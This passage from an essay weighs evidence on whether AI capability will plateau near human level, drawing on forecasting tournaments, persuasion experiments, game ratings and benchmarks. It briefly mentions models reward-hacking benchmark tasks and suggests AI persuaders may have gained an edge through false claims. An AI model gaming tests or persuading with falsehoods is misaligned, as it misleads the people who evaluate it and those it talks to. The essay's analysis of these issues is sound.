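Models have been growing faster than the supply of new text they could usefully learn from. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that a shortage could arrive within this decade. Images, audio and especially video may last longer, but people can't produce those fast enough either.

The obvious substitute is text that models generate themselves. Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output stopped improving and then got worse. One way this can happen is through the loss of rare facts. Suppose that 1% of the original texts mention some fact, and a model generates 100 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 mentions the fact, in which case the successor never learns it and can't pass it on. Each generation loses a few more rare facts this way.

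This result applies to generated text that developers use without selecting or correcting it. If a model solves 30% of a set of problems and a reliable checker discards the failures, the checker adds new information, and the next model learns only from correct solutions, which are better than what the last model typically produced. Developers can also let a model reason for longer and then train its successor to reach the same answers directly, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. Genewein and colleagues cite several projects that used generated data successfully by curating or augmenting it. Simulations can also provide training data. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a very large number of automatically generated tasks, with a filter that selected which of its own interactions it learned from.

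Genewein and colleagues conclude that the shortage may slow progress without stopping it. That seems right for subjects in which software can check answers. The evidence is much weaker for other subjects, because there the conclusion depends on whether skills learned from checkable problems carry over. If they carry over poorly, AI could become far better than people at mathematics and programming while its judgement in law or management stayed close to the level it can learn from human text.

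### The abstraction barrier

Lerchner's abstraction barrier would remain even with unlimited data, if that data were expressed in human concepts. He argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts. In his view, that takes an agent with experience, who can connect physical reality to symbols and back. Current models received concepts such as "force" from people who had already made these connections. They may recombine those concepts with superhuman speed and memory without adding to them.

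Genewein and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text's scientific content is limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right about the outcome, but the thought experiment doesn't show a limit specific to machines. A scholar who had read every book available in 1660 and could only think would not have found general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries, new instruments and many intermediate theories to find it. A fair version would let the model make observations, run experiments and train on what it learned. The barrier would then be learning from text alone, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that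 interactive learning may be needed to overcome it.

AlphaZero is the best existing evidence against a strict barrier. It learned from no human games, yet McGrath and colleagues found that its network had acquired chess concepts that people recognise. So a program can form useful abstractions that nobody gave it. A defender of the barrier can reply that people had already done the hard part by turning the game into pieces, squares and legal moves, whereas nature does not come already described in this way. This reply is fair, but it means the barrier would apply mainly to empirical science, where someone has to decide what to measure, and much less to fields that consist of symbols from the start.

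Even an AI that forms new concepts would have to test them in the real world. Chemical reactions take time, and no simulation can predict a new organism precisely over long periods. Genewein and colleagues expect that this barrier, if serious, could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of experiments, another form of soft cap.

### New concepts in the mathematics of 2026

New concepts from AI might be expected first in mathematics, because it consists of symbols and has reliable checkers. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that include an AI-constructed proof that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under a suitable outside force. They also list a proposed, software-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups, and hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch.

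Proof-checking software can establish that such a proof is correct, but not whether its ideas are new. Asking whether the proof "only recombines" existing concepts doesn't settle this either, because every formal definition consists of earlier ones, and in that sense calculus was a recombination too. Most celebrated proofs by people also rely largely on known tools. If an AI solves a problem on which experts have failed for decades, that is evidence of ability beyond theirs on that problem, and therefore against a ceiling at human level, even if the proof contains no new concept, although a person who guided the work deserves part of the credit.

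The distinction between recombining existing ideas and creating new ones matters more in the long run. If AI only recombines, its progress in a field should slow once it has tried the promising combinations, and further advances would have to wait for people to supply new ideas. It is therefore useful to define a new concept by what it makes possible. Suppose an AI system introduces a definition in a 2,000-line proof, and mathematicians replace it with its meaning in older terms. If the proof grows to 2,100 lines, the definition was a convenient abbreviation, but if it grows to 200,000, the definition captured a structure that the older vocabulary expressed badly. Another sign would be mathematicians using the definition to solve unrelated problems, though that could take years. Researchers would also need the full record of the work to see whether the idea came from the AI system, its human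 partner or an obscure paper in the training data.

A version of the pre-Newtonian experiment would avoid the last of these problems. Researchers could train a model only on mathematics written before some later concept existed, give it a proof checker and the open problems of the time, and see whether it arrives at that concept or an equally useful one. They would have to remove all later texts and any other hints of later mathematics. Success would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier in mathematics, but failure would be harder to interpret because the older literature may be too small to train a capable model.

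## Testing whether the tasks leave room above human performance

Even an AI system that could learn without limit would do little better than people on a task they already do about as well as possible. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful ten-year-old who knows the game never loses, so no superintelligence could beat her. If most important tasks were like this, AI would seem to level off near human performance however capable it became.

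In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think the main human handicap is speed, which is decisive in chess but irrelevant in most other areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the overall system.

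"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", especially when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The paper acknowledges that neither prediction is precise, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as badly calibrated probabilities or limited patience.

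Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have withdrawn either prediction. In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that parts of their framework may eventually need revision and that they were not claiming AI progress would stop. No title in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, a list of their essays up to August 2026, indicates a change. They now mostly emphasize other obstacles. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan stresses the many bottlenecks between an increase in AI's capability and its effects on the economy. Slow adoption by hospitals or courts would delay those effects without limiting what AI can do, so this argument doesn't support the plateau claim.

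### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor, because the outcome is partly random or unknowable. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting and persuasion involve a lot of it and that people already perform close to the limit it sets.

The Brier score shows what such a limit looks like. It is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts q, the expected score is

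p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the forecast. For events that happen 70% of the time, it equals 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecaster can average below that. The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error. Someone who averages 0.23 on these events can improve by at most 0.02, which means their forecasts are typically about 14 percentage points off. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so this forecaster has already made half the possible improvement over a blind guess.

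Nobody can observe p, and what looks like chance may be missing information. Suppose half of the events really had a 95% chance of happening and the other half 45%. Together they would still happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart can't average below 0.21, but one who can tell them apart could average about 0.15. To show that people have reached the limit, someone would therefore have to show both that the best people have stopped improving and that no further information or better method could separate the events.

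Differences between human forecasters are a reason to be cautious about calling errors irreducible. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the people with the best records, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). So some of what ordinary forecasters might have put down to chance was predictable.

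### AI in forecasting tournaments

Two years ago, people were clearly better than AI at forecasting. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, whose answers no model could have read during training. Expert forecasters beat the best model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professionals outscored a team of the best bots by between 9 and 20 points in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In February, Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professionals ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

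By July the gap on ForecastBench had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether superforecasters were more accurate than Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap as large as the one observed could easily arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction markets. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated automatically from statistical databases.

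The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from those answers, a method it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline", though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. Second, on the market questions, forecasters are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. Most had done worse. A forecaster who copied the price would have done very well, so a near-tie on these questions is weak evidence of how well either side forecasts without it.

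An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, Hindustan Times reports. The rankings don't show how far ahead the winner was, and luck affects who comes first in a field that large. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, calls such successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

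AI's lead over the best human forecasters is therefore small, if it exists at all. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. For forecasting, that goes beyond the evidence, since matching people isn't "meaningfully" outperforming them. But the tie doesn't show that there is a ceiling, because AI would also match people before surpassing them. AI forecasters still have fixable faults. Telling the Future notes that they can't read some web pages that people can. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. On those questions, AI has room to improve even if superforecasters are already at the limit.

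People disagree about how much forecasting can improve beyond the best humans. In a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues, which suggests that little predictable variation was left. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, for example with salary caps. The markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points on sports, while professionals beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical.

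Alexander then estimates how much room remains by analogy with earlier advances, such as the improvement of markets over statistical models and the lead of chess programs over grandmasters. He estimates that when a market gives 50% to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would give it 54% to 62% on average. If the AI's forecasts were well calibrated, its Brier score on such questions would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. Alexander describes parts of his calculation as napkin maths, and the result depends largely on the choice of analogy. But even the lowest estimate would be worth a lot to a trader, because someone who wins 54% of even-money bets has about a 99% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets.

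### The persuasion experiments

AI's lead in persuasion is much clearer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released a first version of the study in June. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader and then rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

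The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. All but the randomly recruited group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also helped choose the topics and had paid time to research them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
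| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader's estimated effect exceeded AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

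These margins were large immediately after a conversation, but most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, a median of ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving AI 1.5 points ahead. Neither the AI effect nor the human effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

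AI's lead came from how much it could write. It sent messages averaging 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so part of AI's advantage may have come from false claims.

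This result contradicts the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because speed was decisive on a task where they expected it not to matter. The debaters may have been close to the limit of what anyone can do in 50 words, but a persuader can do much more in 14 minutes than they did.

The prediction remains untested because it concerns getting people to act against their own interests, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The debate experiments also involved strangers communicating by text, so a trusted friend or a skilled negotiator in the same room might do better than the debaters.

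### Which tasks leave room

| Kind of task | What limits the best possible result | Room above trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic prediction | Small measurement errors that grow quickly | Usually little |
| Geopolitical forecasting | Chance and missing information | Uncertain, with AI about level so far |
| Persuasion by text | People's existing views and limited attention | Clear at first, small months later |
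| Mathematics | The length of proofs and the difficulty of finding them | Very large |
| Engineering | Physical laws, materials and cost | Often large |
| Work that depends on experiments | How long each experiment takes | Large in choosing experiments, small in running them |

Chaotic systems such as the weather come closest to setting a true ceiling on performance, because greater intelligence can't make up for imprecise measurements. If small errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

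Geopolitics is a mixed case because better methods may remove some of the obstacles to forecasting it, but chance will remain. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, call it an "algorithm-unfriendly" field because its data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. These difficulties long kept computers behind people, but they are weaknesses of particular methods, and a system that reads the news and compares cases may overcome them.

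Mathematics has no comparable randomness, and AI has recently solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. In engineering, too, people often stop far short of what is possible. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved circuits on production chips. Another system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, each of which could give a user unauthorised control of a computer. Programmers had inspected that code for decades, so human performance at finding flaws can't have been near the limit of what is possible. Room for improvement varies within engineering, though. A designer can't make an engine more efficient than thermodynamics allows, but can often make it cheaper or more durable.

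When progress depends on experiments, the time they take limits how much faster thinking can help, but better judgement can still save years by reducing the number of experiments needed. Suppose a research project takes four years of thinking and six one-year experiments that must run one after another. Instant thinking would shorten it from ten years to six. If the researcher also had better judgement and needed only two of the experiments, the project would take two years.

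### Physical and computational limits

Some limits apply to every task and every possible machine. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. They distinguish physical limits, limits from complexity theory (the study of how many steps a problem requires) and a maximum data efficiency, which is the most any system could learn from a given set of observations. The theory of AIXI describes this maximum formally.

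The speed of light would slow cooperation between distant copies of an AI, because a signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth's surface. But signals in human nerves are more than a million times slower than light, so this limit is far above any signal speed in biology.

Complexity can restrict progress much more severely. A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work for a program that has to try them all. If effective compute grew tenfold every year for a decade, such a program could handle only about 33 more choices at the end than at the start. But better algorithms often avoid trying every combination, and many of the supposed barriers are unproven. For example, many computer scientists assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem needs exponentially many steps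 in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it, which would remove this limit if correct.

The amount of data available limits what an observer can learn from it. For example, to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, and be right 95% of the time, an observer needs more than 10,000 tosses on average. Intelligence doesn't reduce that number, though an intelligent observer might think of examining the coin's shape instead.

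### From one task to ability in general

A ceiling on one task implies a ceiling on general ability only if most other tasks have a ceiling at a similar level. Evidence from mathematics and engineering suggests that they don't. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* makes the related argument that Alexander gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit, even if they are right about irreducible error in forecasting.

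The plateau claim is about the typical person, so a ceiling at the level of trained people would be too high to support it, like the ceiling in the imitation argument. On a rough scale that Astral Codex Ten uses for forecasting, the average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Even if nobody could ever exceed 35, an AI that forecasts as well as the average person could still improve from 0 to 35.

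A limit on predicting an event also doesn't have to limit what someone can do about it. Alexander points out that a better forecaster might also notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, or design better policies. Engineers can't predict the day of an earthquake, but they can design buildings that survive one, and a more capable engineer can design better buildings without getting any better at predicting earthquakes.

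## Checking what happened where AI has already passed people

If something stops AI near human level, the records of fields where AI has already passed people should show it. The check has four steps.

1. Choose a measure that can keep rising after AI passes the best person.
2. Find when AI first matched a human beginner.
3. Find when it passed the best person.
4. Compare the rate of improvement before and after.

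If AI improves steadily through the human range and beyond it, there is no ceiling near human level, at least for that task. A slowdown is harder to interpret, because it could come from a ceiling, a flawed measure, or developers losing interest once their program has beaten the human champion.

The research group AI Impacts (2020) has dated the crossing in several fields.

| Field | Human beginner level | Past the best person | Years between |
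|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Draughts also took more than 30 years. In StarCraft, a computer strategy game, AI took about 20 years just to go from beginner to high professional level.

### Chess

Chess has the longest record and the best measure. In the Elo rating system, which has no maximum rating, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points.

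According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program had a rating of about 800 in 1957, which is a beginner's level. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851 and also above the highest rating any person has reached since, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. By July 2020 the best program had 3558. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year in the 49 years before the crossing and about 47 a year in the 14 years after it. (The article's opening summary gives 11 years for the second period, but its own dates give 14.)

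The 1957 figure is weak because AI Impacts could find no source for the diagram it comes from. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a better record, the Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly rating list, which begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631. Ratings rose by about 58 points a year from then until 2006, so by this calculation progress after 2006 was about a fifth slower. Neither calculation shows a plateau. The 1984 program was already a little better than the average player, who is rated about 1500, and programs gained over 1,900 more points by 2020.

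These numbers give only a rough date for when chess programs passed people. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player. Programs' ratings also come mostly from games against other programs. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, a site that runs such tests, gives ratings in "Celo" (computer Elo) because it considers human ratings meaningless at this strength. On its list, Stockfish 19 has 3905 and a test version from November 2026 has 3920. These ratings can't be compared with the Swedish ones, but the 15-point gap means that the newer version should score about 52% against the older. Progress in chess may now be slow, but any ceiling it is approaching is far above the best human player.

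Gaining a constant number of points per year took exponentially growing computing power, as one would expect under a soft cap. The Swedish list tests each program on hardware of its time, and the processor's clock speed rose from 4 MHz in 1984 to 3.6 GHz in 2020, a factor of 900. Programmers also improved the software. Steady gains already required exponentially more computing power in the amateur range, so reaching human level did not cause this.

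### Go

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017. In May of that year, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. In October, a new version trained only by playing against itself beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a gain of about 360 points in five months by the Elo formula. The 2017 date is therefore fairly safe, because even if the May version had been lucky and would normally have won only 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have been his equal by the same formula.

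Go programs kept improving after they passed the best human player. Grace has no comparable ratings for later years, so Go is weaker evidence than chess about whether progress lasted.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) claim that AI tends to move quickly from human to superhuman performance rather than plateau. Their example is also Go, where programs went from strong amateur to superhuman in a few months. This is compatible with Grace's 30 years, because she starts from beginners. Programs spent nearly all of those decades at amateur level, then passed the professionals almost at once when a new method arrived. Progress can therefore be slow for much longer than five years at levels that many people reach, even where no ceiling exists, and the slow period gives little warning of when it will end.

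### Image recognition

After AI passed people, progress slowed much more sharply in image recognition than in chess. The ImageNet test asks for the main object in a photograph and allows five guesses. Five untrained people took the test for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error rate was 19%. AlexNet, a neural network, had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012. The better of two trained annotators had an error rate of 5.1%, and a network reached 4.5% in 2015. Improvement continued until at least 2020, but more slowly.

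Progress had to slow, however, because an error rate can't fall below zero. The best error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 4.5% in 2015, or 4.7 points a year. At that pace it would have reached zero within another year. Some of ImageNet's official labels are also wrong, so even a perfect system would be marked wrong on some images. The human benchmark is based on only one person and 1,500 images, which gives a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, more than the network's lead in 2015. ImageNet therefore provides no real evidence for or against a ceiling at human level.

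It also shows that a single test may measure little of the ability it is named after. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still outperformed models at understanding images in real applications, years after models had passed them on ImageNet. One reason is that researchers had no measure of an image's difficulty, so a data set could consist mostly of easy images without anyone noticing.

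### The "no human ceiling" assumption

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind plan for making advanced AI safe, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) generalize from successes like these. They assume that AI will keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable person, and they support this assumption with three claims.

1. AI has convincingly outperformed people at several tasks. They cite Go, shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the prediction of protein structures, and a chess program with a rating of 3643, which should score 98.8% against Carlsen at his best.
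2. AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks.
3. There is no principled argument that AI will stop improving when it matches the best people.

The evidence for superhuman performance is solid, and it disproves any claim that machines can't exceed people at tasks that require thought. But the tasks are not a representative sample, because each has an easy, reliable way to score an answer, which AlphaZero's method of learning by self-play needs. Fields without such scores, such as management and history, would be missing from the list whether AI had stalled at human level in them or had passed people without anyone being able to prove it.

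The trend towards general systems doesn't fill this gap. Each superhuman system on the list can do only one thing, while Shah and colleagues describe the general systems of the time as mostly well below human experts. OpenAI's o1, their best example of a general system approaching experts, ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems. A chess program's success doesn't show that a language model can surpass the best lawyers, because the two learn in different ways. That evidence can only come from general models, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are a start.

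Shah and colleagues call their support for the third claim "somewhat anecdotal", because it consists mainly of having searched for principled arguments for a ceiling and found none. They add that the superhuman systems often work quite differently from people, which makes human limits less likely to apply to them. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since discussed one such argument, Lerchner's abstraction barrier, though it is disputed. A safety plan can use the assumption if it is a serious possibility, but a forecast needs stronger support for it.

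### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Testing whether general models have reached a plateau requires a scale that covers many tasks and has room above the best models' scores. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that models typically reach the maximum score on an individual benchmark within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so researchers can compare models released years apart even if no single benchmark distinguishes each from its rivals.

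The index works by assigning each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the scores on each benchmark. In its simplest form, the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is the steepness of the curve. With a = 0.2, a model 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, a model at that difficulty 50%, one 10 points above it 88% and one 20 points above it 98%. Equal steps in capability thus produce a slow start, a steep rise and a flat top. This is also a reason for caution about a finding that Genewein and colleagues take from the International AI Safety Report. The report found faster gains and saturation on many benchmarks, which they read as a sign that ability has grown faster than linearly. But a benchmark score accelerates through the lower half of the curve even when ability grows at a constant rate.

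The best score on the index has risen at a roughly steady rate since September 2024, by 14 to 16 points a year depending on which models mark the start and end. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, up from 150 for GPT-5 ten months earlier. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so a lead of a point or two between models means little.

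According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the rate of improvement rose by 90% in April 2024, around when developers began to rely on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. This fits the imitation argument but is only weak evidence for it, since developers were also moving their effort to reasoning models.

The index also shows how a pause can be mistaken for a plateau. GPT-4 set a record of 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. That pause came shortly before the fastest growth on record, which is one reason the plateau claim needs a period as long as five years.

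However, the index doesn't mark human level. Epoch calls a score on its own "an abstract number", and the scale is set by the scores of two AI models, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. If models passed the typical person on these benchmarks between GPT-4 and Fable 5, they did not slow down afterwards. If they haven't passed the typical person yet, the index can't show whether they will plateau when they do. Researchers could find out which is true by giving the same benchmarks to a representative sample of adults. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

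AI can also progress without raising the top score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reported that the two models had the same score on a similar index, but that Astra cost about 40% as much per task. Lower costs let developers run more copies, which matters for the claim that progress will continue through groups. But like gains in speed, lower costs aren't evidence against a plateau in single systems.

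The most recent evidence is a study of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to Globaïa's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. That judgement covers only one company and a fifth of the time that the plateau claim requires. Outsiders also have to trust METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

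### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure has a more natural unit than the Epoch index. It estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, has models attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that relates task length to success. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is the horizon, a simple version of the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

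1/(1 + t/h).

A model with a horizon of eight hours would succeed at 89% of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks.

The time horizon grew quickly for years, and Epoch found that its growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024. But METR can no longer measure it for the strongest models, because too few of its tasks are hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even this enlarged set as "nearly saturated".

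The set then gives little information about a model's horizon. Suppose all 31 long tasks took people 16 hours. By the simple curve, a model with a horizon of 64 hours would solve about 25 of them, and one with a horizon of 128 hours about 28. Doubling the horizon would add only about three solved tasks, a difference that luck alone could produce. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to measure how long people need for them, and timing people on a month-long task is expensive.

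Some measurements are also missing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results may appear some time after a model's release, or never, so a chart with no recent points at the top doesn't show that progress has stopped. METR's results are evidence against a plateau for tasks up to the longest it can measure reliably, but they don't show whether progress continues on harder work.

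### Errors in reading benchmarks

FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of difficult mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can go from too hard to too easy. In August 2025, a small model, GPT-5 mini, scored 78% on practice problems for a school competition but only 19% on FrontierMath. When Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection, launched in July 2025, the best model had solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 98%. Epoch corrected the problems in between, so the two Tier 4 scores aren't strictly comparable, but corrections alone can't explain such a rise.

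This is strong evidence against a plateau at the level of the typical person, who could solve almost none of these problems. It is weaker evidence of ability beyond experts, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. The next model can gain at most two points on Tier 4, even if it is a far better mathematician, so a chart of Tier 4 alone would look like a plateau. A plateau is believable only if models also stall on tests that leave plenty of room for improvement. Problems that nobody has solved, such as the Riemann hypothesis before November, are one such test.

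A change in the software used to run a test can have the opposite effect and look like a jump in ability. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and at 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. Both results date from the day of the model's release. If ARC Prize had published the higher result a month after the lower one, Astra would have seemed to gain 37 points without any change to the model.

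With the standard software, the best score had been about 0.5% in March. Progress since then has been very fast, but it took place below human level, so it doesn't show what happens above it. OpenAI's claim that Astra saturates the test is true only of the higher result. A well-designed set of tools around a model can be a legitimate part of an AI system, but testers who change those tools have to retest older models before comparing scores over time.

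METR did this in January when it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. It recalculated the horizons of 14 models with the new software and a revised set of tasks, and every horizon changed somewhat. Because METR changed both at once, the shift in any one model's horizon doesn't show which change caused it. But the recalculated horizons can still be compared with one another.

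Bad problems can make a score too low or too high. Some of the tasks that METR changed or removed had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, which can cause correct work to be marked wrong. Such faults can create a false ceiling. If 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model will score only 90%. Other tasks were easy to "reward-hack", meaning that a model could get a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Reward hacking inflates scores, and so does contamination, when a model has seen the problems during training. If 10% of the problems have leaked, a model that solves all of those but only 40% of the rest will score 46%. A better model that hasn't seen the leaked problems and solves 44% of the whole test would then appear worse.

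### Where models remain below people

The clearest weakness is learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI gets better at a hard task with repeated attempts. The results suggest that current models struggle to improve this way, and Epoch calls the game one that AI can't master. AlphaZero needed a huge number of training games to become superhuman at board games, while a released language model has to learn within a few attempts.

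AI also has room to improve at ordinary computer work. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released two months earlier. Astra also takes about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. Models are improving at these tasks, but without a score for people on the same tasks, we can't tell whether they have reached human level.

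These weaknesses affect when the plateau claim can be tested. A model that can't learn a new game by playing it may outperform most mathematicians and still fall short of the typical person in one of the faculties Burnell and colleagues list. The five years have not begun for that faculty, and rapid progress in it would only show that AI is catching up. In mathematics, where models are already far above the typical person, the same rate of progress is direct evidence against a plateau.

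## Estimating whether research can keep AI improving past human level

AI progress may also slow down near human level because human engineers and researchers have designed AI so far. Designers may find it easy to build systems less able than themselves, hard to build equals and very hard to build anything better. On this argument, human ability matters only because the designers are human, and Martian engineers would get stuck near the Martian level.

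### The designer-level argument

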